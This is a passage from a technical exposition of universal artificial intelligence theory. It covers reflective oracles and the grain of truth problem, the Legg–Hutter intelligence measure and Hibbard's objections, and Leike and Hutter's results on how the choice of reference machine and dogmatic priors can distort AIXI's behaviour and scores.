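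*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how delicate this is with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One class of policies contains "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for each t, together with the policy that never defects first. If a player is sure that the opponent follows one of these, the best response is to defect just before the opponent is likely to, or never to defect first, and both responses are in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

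### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulation contains the other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a solution in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

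Each question is whether a given program T outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, such as when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random.

This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability s, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. If s were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, making s equal to 1. If s were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, making s equal to 0. Only s = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, and T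 outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Putnam used the same trick of doing the opposite of a prediction to defeat computable predictors, but against a reflective oracle it only makes the outcome random.

Leike and colleagues define a hypothesis class of all the environments that a program with access to random bits and a reflective oracle can compute. The class contains every computable environment. For any prior that a program can approximate from below, it also contains the mixture over its environments and the Bayes-optimal policy for that mixture. This solves the grain of truth problem, because an agent with such a prior gives positive weight to worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself.

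The following step shows how the oracle makes the optimal policy computable within the class. Suppose the agent has to choose between actions α and β, and V(α) and V(β) are the best values it can expect after each. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes α. If β is better, the oracle must answer no. The oracle can answer at random only if the two values are equal, and then either action is optimal.

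Although no program can compute a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues show that at least one is *limit computable*. This means a program can produce guesses at its answers that converge on the correct ones, but without a bound on how far off each guess is. Their program builds ever larger and finer tables of answers and backtracks whenever it can't extend a table consistently.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle of this kind can't be used to determine which programs eventually stop, so the new class excludes any world that reveals this. The repair still requires an assumption about the world, though a weaker one than computability. It also keeps the unequal weights, since the prior can still favour short programs.

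Bayesian agents with a grain of truth can still play badly. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such agents come to play nearly best responses in a repeated game if they know the rules and know that the other players are Bayesian too. They can fail if they have to discover what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they don't.

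Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The second could also win every round, by reversing the first player's pattern. Yet both policies can be Bayes-optimal if each player's prior gives a high probability to never earning anything again after deviating from its current policy. Neither player then finds deviating worth the risk, so neither learns that there is no such penalty.

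Leike and colleagues prove a more positive result for asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do about as well as possible from wherever they are in every environment of the class. If every player is such an agent, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if none knew the game in advance. An agent can achieve asymptotic optimality by Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that Thompson-sampling versions of the Bayes-optimal policies also belong to the class, so agents in an unknown game can give each other positive weight.

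### Agents that predict their own actions

These agents can have accurate beliefs about one another, but each still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation between agent and environment by making each hypothesis a whole *universe*, which gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore has to learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent, also predicts its own actions but keeps the separation.

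This matters when agents resemble one another, because an agent's own action is then evidence about what the others will do. For example, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as independent of its own will always defect, because if it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability p, defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and cooperating only 0.6p.

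Suppose the agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability s. Cooperating is worth 0.6s and defecting is worth 1 − 0.8s, so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.71. If the opponent is an exact copy, s is close to 1 and both cooperate. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

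The universal prior favors such beliefs because a program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to describe the agent only once, so it is much shorter than a program for two unrelated agents of the same complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy always contains some information about its environment.

Reflective oracles make it possible to build a class that includes all computable universes and gives agents a grain of truth. An agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even though the other agents are also predicting it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses similar tools to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

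Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent follows a policy close to the best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar it is to the other agents. These beliefs become accurate about what happens but can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes. Two agents may therefore keep defecting because each wrongly believes that the other would exploit any attempt to cooperate.

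## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed defining an agent's intelligence as its expected value under the universal prior. This puts all agents on a single scale, with AIXI at the top because no agent can have a higher expected value.

### From ten definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists. The definition from Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, was about adapting to circumstances, W. V. Bingham's was about solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg's was about achieving whatever you want in life. They found that in all ten, an individual deals with something outside itself and can succeed or fail at some goal. The definitions also emphasise learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter's own definition,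 the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, combines these features.

Other definitions list abilities. One signed by 52 experts includes reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and don't specify which ones an agent needs, since a machine might succeed through abilities that humans lack.

Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

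Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, V(π, μ) is the agent's value in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The sum covers all computable environments that meet a condition on rewards.

The set of environments represents the "wide range". Legg and Hutter wanted it to be as large as possible, but most conceivable environments have no finite description, have little structure for an agent to learn, and could not be used in a test run by a computer. They therefore limited the set to computable environments, which still include games of chance.

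The value V represents the "ability to achieve goals". Legg and Hutter didn't want a different measure of intelligence for every discount rate γ, so they dropped discounting and instead required that an environment's total reward never exceed 1. V is then the expected total reward. For example, an environment could offer at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The relative weight of early and late rewards is still a choice, but it is now part of each environment's definition.

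The factor 2^(−K(μ)) determines how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor correctly, so they weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. An environment can have very complicated rules and still be easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The sum is finite because K is defined using a *prefix* machine, on which no complete program is the beginning of another. If the machine's input is a sequence of fair coin tosses, the probability that it begins with a particular n-bit program is 1/2^n. The input can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 could all be programs, but their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 already add up to 1, so there could not be a fifth. Since V lies between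 0 and 1, so does Υ.

Legg points out that Υ(π) equals the agent's value in the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximises when adapted to the same condition on rewards.

### An example with three environments

Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Complexity | Weight | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

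The scores are

Υ(A) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 + 0.00098 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

Υ(B) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 0.9 + 0.00098 × 0.9 ≈ 0.154

A scores higher, although B does far better in two of the three environments and would easily outscore A if all three had equal weight. After weighting, A's lead in the simplest environment contributes 0.1, while B's leads in the other two contribute only 0.025 and 0.0008.

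If the complexities 2 and 10 are swapped, so that A's best environment becomes the most complex, A's score falls to about 0.029 and B's rises to about 0.254, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The invariance theorem allows two reference machines to assign complexities that differ this much if its constant c is at least 8 bits, which is very small for a translator between programming languages.

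### How simple agents compare

Legg and Hutter expect an agent that acts at random to score lower than any agent that isn't trying to fail. A slightly better agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It picks the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. This agent can exploit many simple regularities, but not an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. To do that, its table must also include its recent actions.

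Looking ahead also helps an agent earn more reward. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom in cycle k earns 1/2^(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 1/2^(k+1). Over the two cycles, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, except when a random action sends it up the slide. An agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb.

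Legg and Hutter conclude that Υ rises with each improvement, but their argument is informal. An agent whose table covers a longer history needs more experience to fill it, so it may learn more slowly and receive less reward where a shorter table is enough. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and they think some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

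### Hibbard's biased machine

Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of reference machine can change how agents rank, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that some constraint on the machine is necessary, because without one the measure can depend almost entirely on a single environment.

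Suppose someone wants chess against a particular opponent to dominate the score. Hibbard's construction uses a machine that works as follows:

- If the program is the single bit 1, the machine runs the chess environment.
- If the program begins with between one and twenty 0s followed by a 1, the machine never produces anything.
- If the program begins with twenty-one 0s, the machine removes them and runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine.

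This machine is still universal, since it can run any program after the twenty-one 0s. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. An agent that always wins at chess and can do nothing else therefore scores at least 0.5, while one that excels at everything else but always loses at chess scores less than 0.000001.

AIXI is certain to have the highest score only when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Hibbard considers an environment that contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives some other agent the full reward. The other agent can outscore AIXI if most of the available reward comes in those steps and the measure's reference machine gives this environment a large weight. Leike and Hutter later proved a more general theorem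 about how far the choice of machine can change Υ.

Legg mentions Peter Dayan's suggestion that the agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next. An intelligent agent could then learn which environments the machine favours. This would help an agent that started with the wrong expectations, but on the chess machine the agent would mainly learn chess, and its other skills would still add almost nothing to its score.

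### A tie among finite environments

Hibbard also considered what happens to the measure if environments are finite. He cited an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and the agent's action determine its next state, the observation and the reward.

In Hibbard's version of the measure, the environments are all the finite-state machines whose number of states lies between a lower and an upper limit. He gives each size a weight and divides it equally among the machines of that size. The agent's score is the weighted average of its values in these environments. Since there are finitely many environments, larger machines can have more weight than smaller ones, and agents can have more time to learn them.

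He adds the condition that a machine can never return to an earlier state, and proves that every agent then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

For any state s and action a, the proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 0 when the agent takes action a in state s with one that gives 1 instead and is otherwise identical. An agent has the same experiences in both machines until it reaches s, so it is equally likely to take action a there in either. It can never come back to s and use what it learned. Whatever the agent does, the next reward is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1.

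Without the condition, agents can do better than this. Suppose a machine has a single state and two buttons, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, an agent that always presses the left button averages 0.5 per press. An agent that tries the left button first and switches to the right if the reward is 0 averages 0.75 from the second press on.

Hibbard argues that the condition holds in the physical world, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state. People still learn, because they meet situations that are similar but not identical. Giving equal weight to all machines of the same size makes such learning impossible, because an agent can then infer nothing from one state about what will happen in similar ones. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can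 predict the future from the past.

Legg and Hutter believed that their measure was safe from the no-free-lunch objection, which Edmonds and others had raised against it, because its weights are not uniform. But some reference machines give nearly uniform weights to a set of environments on which all agents tie when the environments are weighted equally. Hibbard wanted to construct such a reference machine from his finite-state environments. This was difficult because different finite-state machines can behave identically, and Υ counts each behaviour only once.

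Tables that list a reward for every sequence of actions avoid this difficulty. With two actions, three steps and a reward of 0 or 1/3 at each step, there are 14 possible sequences of one, two or three actions. That gives 2^14 = 16,384 tables, no two of which behave alike. The chess machine can be changed so that a 1 followed by 14 more bits selects one of these tables. Each table then has a complexity of 15 bits, and together they have half the weight. Every agent's average value over the tables is 1/2, so every agent, including AIXI, scores between 0.25 and 0.250001. Legg and Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch objection therefore works only if something rules out machines like this.

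Hibbard addresses this by defining environments in an ordinary programming language with a fixed amount of memory. A lower limit on program length stops a few very short programs from dominating, and an upper limit keeps the number of environments finite. Actions and observations are numbers. In short programs that combine arithmetic with if-then rules, a small change in the agent's action usually produces a small change in the result, so the agent can learn from similar cases.

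He recognises that this favours environments that resemble the physical world, and he considers that an advantage because he thinks our idea of intelligence ultimately comes from using our minds in that world. The remedy excludes the chess machine, but people still have to agree on a language and on the two limits.

### Too much weight on simple environments

On any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines almost all of an agent's score. Legg accepts that, as a result, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a program that can only learn to predict endless 0s or endless 1s, because these sequences have much shorter descriptions than chess. He admits that most people would expect the opposite, but argues that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also learn to predict a row of 0s. He also accepts that, by this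 measure, AI went backwards when researchers turned from simple general systems to specialised ones.

Legg also thinks a technical definition needn't match everyday usage. Someone who feels full of energy on a spring morning isn't using "energy" as physicists do, but that is no reason for physicists to change their definition. This is fair for borderline cases. But Legg and Hutter also cite the sensible ranking of simple agents as evidence for their definition, so a ranking that seems wrong should count against it.

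Hibbard argues that short programs deserve extra weight in Solomonoff's theory, where they are candidate explanations of data, but not in the Legg–Hutter measure, where they are environments that test an agent. Longer programs tend to define harder tests, so they should arguably count for more. He concedes that the weights must eventually shrink because there are infinitely many programs. Short programs can also define hard tests, such as finding one password among a million.

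His other complaint is that Υ counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn. Lucky guesses in simple environments can then outweigh skill in complex ones. Legg and Hutter count early rewards deliberately, because they consider speed of learning to be part of intelligence.

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* replaces the weighted sum with levels of difficulty. The agent predicts bits from a finite-state machine, and each bit can depend on the agent's previous guesses. The agent passes if it eventually stops making mistakes. Its intelligence is the largest number m for which it passes against every machine with at most m states, and a second number measures how long it takes to do so. For any m, a finite agent can reach that level by simulating all the machines with up to m states and predicting with the first one on its list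 that fits the data so far.

This measure gives agents time to learn, and a high score requires success against complicated machines. But the simplest environments matter even more than they do in Υ. An agent that fails against a single one-state machine scores 0, however well it does against all the others.

### A score that nobody can compute

Υ is incomputable because K is. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of statistical tests. But if those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that counted as random because it passed them all.

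The comparison justifies having an ideal definition, but it doesn't help anyone rank two agents. The three environments in the example have a total weight of about 0.28. Any other environments on the full list could have a total weight of up to 0.72, which is enough to overturn A's lead of 0.074. To be sure of the ranking, we would need to know the agents' values in enough of those other environments.

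Legg and Hutter propose estimating Υ from a large sample of environments, with a computable substitute for K. One candidate is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for a very long time no longer counts as simple. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) worked towards a practical test, although Hibbard notes that this test uses finitely many environments and so can't distinguish between agents above a certain level.

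### Reward as the currency

Legg and Hutter use reward because they can't assume that an agent understands language. Experimenters have the same problem with animals and solve it with food. But a low score may mean only that the agent didn't work out what the task was.

A common objection is that the universe doesn't provide rewards. Legg and Hutter agree that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that in humans this interpretation happens internally, as with pain. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make its score meaningless. They think a goal system separate from both agent and environment would be more accurate, but they treat the goal system as part of the environment to keep the framework simple.

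Legg also considers people whose intelligence doesn't show in what they achieve, such as someone thinking about a problem in a dark room, or a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He says that when we call such people intelligent, we mean that they would show their intelligence under some reasonable set-up, which for the child might include a bribe.

However, Υ measures how well an agent obtains reward, and the formula has no term for whether the agent is trying to obtain it. A machine that skilfully pursued its own goal and ignored the reward signal would have a low Υ, and there might be no incentive that would make it seek reward. Υ therefore matches an agent's general ability only if the agent is trying to obtain reward.

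### The demand to do well at everything

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the measure because they think no system could feasibly cover all computable tasks. But Υ gives partial credit, and an agent can score highly while failing in most environments. Genewein and colleagues use the score to show that intelligence is a continuum, rather than using it literally. This lets them discuss progress beyond human level without fixing exact thresholds. They suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could give more weight to tasks of interest to humans now and in the future. Strictly limiting the set to those tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

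Legg and Hutter considered whether a more general no-free-lunch theorem might limit the intelligence of computable agents, but knew of no such theorem. They wrote that if humans exceeded such a limit, this would prove that something incomputable contributes to human performance.

Computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. AIXI's expected total reward is finite, so nearly all of it comes in the first n steps if n is large enough. With finitely many possible percepts, a finite table can list AIXI's action after every history of up to n steps. An agent that uses this table is computable and has the same expected reward as AIXI over those n steps.

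Such an agent resembles the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds convincing conversations by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. Block thought this machine would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they care only about how well an agent performs, not how it works, so they would call the machine intelligent.

Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave efficiency out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But the resources the table needs go far beyond a difference in brain size. With only two possible percepts at each step, a table for 100 steps would need more than 10^30 entries, and no program can work out in general what those entries should be.

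## How the choice of reference machine changes the answer

By the invariance theorem, switching reference machines changes complexities by at most a constant number of bits. A bad choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, but it may permanently worsen the performance of an agent such as AIXI.

### Why a constant matters more to an agent

Suppose a predictor gives a weight of 0.9 to a source that produces only 0s and 0.1 to a source that produces only 1s. If the data are all 1s, it makes one mistake, rules out the first source and is right from then on. Even if the second source started with a weight of one in a million, the predictor would make only one mistake, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. More generally, if a change of machine makes the true source ten bits more complex, Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error rises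 by about 3.5.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior makes an action look bad enough, it will never take that action and never find out that the prior was wrong. The diner choosing between two cafés had a mild form of this problem, because a diner with enough lunches left would eventually try the new one. With some priors, an agent would never try the action, however long it lived.

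In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a prior for any computable policy. They call it the *dogmatic prior* because it makes the agent follow the policy, however arbitrary, to avoid hell (a reward of 0 forever).

### The dogmatic prior

Imagine an agent with two buttons. As long as it presses the left one, it earns 0.5 per step. It has two hypotheses about what happens if it ever presses the right one:

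- The reward is 0 forever after. This has a weight of 0.9.
- The reward is 1 forever after. This has a weight of 0.1.

Pressing left forever is worth 0.5. Pressing right is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent presses left. Both hypotheses predicted the reward of 0.5 it then receives, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the agent faces the same choice again. It will never press the right button, even if doing so would permanently double its reward.

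A more patient agent would be no more willing to press right. The diner who tried the new café risked only one bad lunch, but here both outcomes are permanent, so pressing right is worth 0.1 whatever the discount rate. The agent would try it only if the left button gave a reward of less than 0.1.

Leike and Hutter's general construction works in the same way:

1. Take any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and any small positive number ε.
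2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can approximate ξ from below and compute π. This is enough for ν to belong to the hypothesis class.
3. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment that has a positive weight in ξ still has one in ξ′, so ξ′ is also universal.
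4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts. Their shares of the weight therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
5. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Whenever ξ predicts a value above ε for following π, the next action of π is the only optimal one.

The example with two buttons corresponds to ε = 1/9.

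The machine behind this prior can be very close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that running an ordinary program on it takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or ten bits when ε is 1/1,000. The same ten bits that raised a predictor's error limit by 3.5 are therefore enough to keep an agent following any policy that it expects to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI do badly at tasks that look easy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI will also get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. In a slot-machine problem, it can get stuck on any machine that gives some reward. The prior does not harm prediction if the agent maximizes only its next reward, because future punishment then has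 no effect on its choices.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

The dogmatic prior has drastic consequences for the Legg–Hutter measure Υ, which uses a universal mixture to weight environments. Leike and Hutter prove three results, each of which holds for every ε above 0:

- For any mixture used to measure intelligence, there is another mixture such that an AIXI planning with the second scores within ε of the lowest possible Υ under the first.
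- For any particular AIXI, there is a mixture under which it scores at most ε while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a mixture under which it scores within ε of the best agent.

To prove the first result, they take a computable policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about it. An agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible gets the minimum score, so this AIXI does almost as badly. For the second, they use an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and give that environment a weight of 1 − ε. The third proof uses the dogmatic prior again. With the right reference machine, the policy "do nothing" has an intelligence score less than ε below the maximum.

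Hibbard had already shown that the choice of reference machine can make chess dominate the score. Leike and Hutter's results are stronger because they cover every computable policy and show that AIXI itself can score near the bottom. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

Pareto optimality does not depend on the reference machine, because its definition involves no weights. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

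Suppose a policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. Then the two policies must choose differently at some point in some history, say after five steps. Consider an environment that replays those five steps and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than σ, so no such σ exists. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only five percepts and one action. The result resembles Belot's absolute theorems about prediction.

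Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau's papers of 2010 and 2013 showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so it is not guaranteed to learn to act well eventually in every one. This left open whether AIXI succeeds in narrower classes, such as all slot-machine problems or all sequence-prediction tasks. The dogmatic prior shows that even for these classes there is no guarantee without some assumption about the reference machine.

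Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's biases. Adding an extra drive to explore can help, though exploration has its own dangers.

### The no-free-lunch objection one level up

Legg and Hutter answered the no-free-lunch objection by giving problems unequal weights. The reference machine determines those weights, so the objection may now apply to the choice of machine instead of the choice of problem.

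The best evidence for this is another construction by Leike and Hutter, the *indifference prior*, which makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. For example, suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and lives for three steps. Every program on the reference machine begins with three extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the agent's action to the environment. The eight patterns of swaps are equally likely, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any of the eight sequences of actions. All policies therefore have the same expected reward.

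This is a no-free-lunch tie under a universal prior. It occurs even though the prior still halves a program's weight for each extra bit, which was supposed to break the tie. With a dogmatic prior there is no tie, but the machine's designer can make any computable policy the winner.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the reference machine. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* draws a similar lesson for classification, where the no-free-lunch theorems rule out any absolute justification for choosing a simple class of hypotheses.

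But this differs from the original objection, because Leike and Hutter show that bad machines exist, not that good and bad machines balance out. For all policies to tie across all machines, there would have to be a way of averaging over the machines. There are infinitely many machines, so they can't all have equal weight.

A predictor will eventually learn every computable source whichever universal machine it uses, whereas Wolpert's result that all algorithms tie on average applies to prediction too. The bound on the predictor's errors includes a constant that depends on the machine, and this constant can be large enough to matter. The indifference machine for a lifetime of m steps has no programs of m bits or fewer, so it gives no guarantee against mistakes in the first m steps. That machine is also built for a particular lifetime, and the proof of indifference fails if the agent lives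 longer.

Wolpert's tie comes from a symmetry between problems, while the dogmatic prior makes the agent expect permanent punishment for something it hasn't tried. Leike and Hutter mention an exception for *ergodic* Markov decision processes, where the agent observes the current state fully and can always get back to any state it has left, so it can't be trapped in permanent punishment. If the hypothesis class contains only environments of this kind, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually acts as well as possible, whatever positive weights the prior assigns.

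The no-free-lunch objection therefore applies fully to the measure Υ, because a score is a weighted average and the choice of reference machine determines the weights. It applies only partly to agents, because a bad prior does lasting harm only if the agent might do something irreversible or is too impatient to experiment.

### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter consider both of their own constructions unnatural. The obvious remedy is to allow only natural machines, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste.

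In 2005, Hutter proposed requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one. Environments that are very complicated on the standard machine could then not have very short programs on the chosen one. One could also require a short translator in the other direction.

These tests exclude the indifference machine for long lifetimes, since running an ordinary program on it takes m extra bits. They are less effective against the dogmatic machine, where running an ordinary program took only ten extra bits when ε was 1/1,000. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε, and this description is short if π is "do nothing". The tests can therefore rule out a dogmatic machine with a complicated policy, but one with a simple policy could pass unless the limit on translator length is very tight. Leike and Hutter also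 point out that the proposal only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid relying on a standard machine. He takes an ordinary universal machine, which he calls nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses. The nice machine gives s a probability of about 1 in 2^1,000,000. A bad machine prints s if its input is 0, and if its input starts with 1, it runs the rest of the input on the nice machine. The bad machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of at least one half.

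Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The bad machine can imitate the nice one after reading a single 1, but the nice machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one, because its input has to include s. To turn this into a random walk, we feed a universal machine bits chosen by coin toss. After each bit, the walk moves to the machine that would treat the remaining input in the same way. If only one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give a universal prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

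Müller proved that the walk has no such pattern. He built an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which Mᵢ reads i bits and becomes an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0s, or the next machine in the series otherwise. The walk continues from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, and from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8. The product of these probabilities over the whole series is about 0.29, so the walk has at least that chance of following the series forever. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any particular machine falls to zero.

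The walk does settle into stable weights for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, each machine in the set resets to one particular universal machine U whenever a certain string appears in the input. But the weights depend on the string and on U, both of which someone still has to choose.

Müller also found a deeper reason for the failure. We can apply any computable renaming of strings, such as one that swaps s with a string of a million 1s, to the output of every machine. If one machine could imitate another before the renaming, it still can afterwards, with the same input. A criterion based on imitation therefore can't determine whether s or the string of 1s is the simple one. He argues that this ambiguity will affect every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine, not just his own. The later *Law without law* (2017), which derives aspects of physics from algorithmic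 probability, fixes an arbitrary universal machine in its definitions.

The indifference prior relies on the same ambiguity, but with actions instead of outputs. It gives equal weight to every way of swapping left and right, so averaging over them cancels out anything the agent could learn. To avoid a tie, someone has to treat some names as more natural than others.

### Treating the machine as a belief or fitting it to data

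Another response is to accept that the answer depends on the reference machine and treat the machine as a statement of the agent's initial beliefs, which is how many Bayesians regard all priors. On this view, the agent that never presses the right button is not malfunctioning, because anyone 90 per cent sure that the button led to permanent hell would not press it either.

This is consistent, but it concedes a lot. Bayesians often defend subjective priors on the grounds that people with different priors will come to agree as data accumulate, but for an agent this holds only for the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, and the agent with two buttons is right that the left one gives a reward of 0.5, but its error about the right one can last forever. The loss is greater for the measure Υ, which is no longer the objective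 scale that Hutter wanted. If two examiners with different machines disagree about which agent is more intelligent, no experiment on the agents will settle who is right.

Genewein and colleagues think the choice of machine may matter in practice. They tentatively suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a large model to predict all of it. The model would learn which patterns are common in the data and predict similar patterns in new problems. In effect, it would have a prior fitted to our world, and nobody would have to write down a reference machine.

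This is a sensible way to choose weights for prediction but less reliable for action, because data can correct beliefs only about actions that somebody has taken. A million records of agents that pressed the left button and earned 0.5 would leave the weights at 0.9 and 0.1. One record of an agent pressing the right button in the same environment and earning 1 would reduce the weight of the hell hypothesis to zero. Genewein and colleagues note, in a different context, that watching others act is sometimes not enough to learn to make decisions.

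Fitting a prior to data also requires choices. Someone decides which sources are interesting, and the model needs an inductive bias to go beyond its data.

### Weakness instead of simplicity

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, rejects simplicity altogether as a way to choose hypotheses. Leike's work on AIXI convinced him that any claim about AIXI's performance is subjective. He thinks this is because complexity depends on how a hypothesis is written, not on what the hypothesis does. He proposes that learners instead prefer the *weakest* hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the least.

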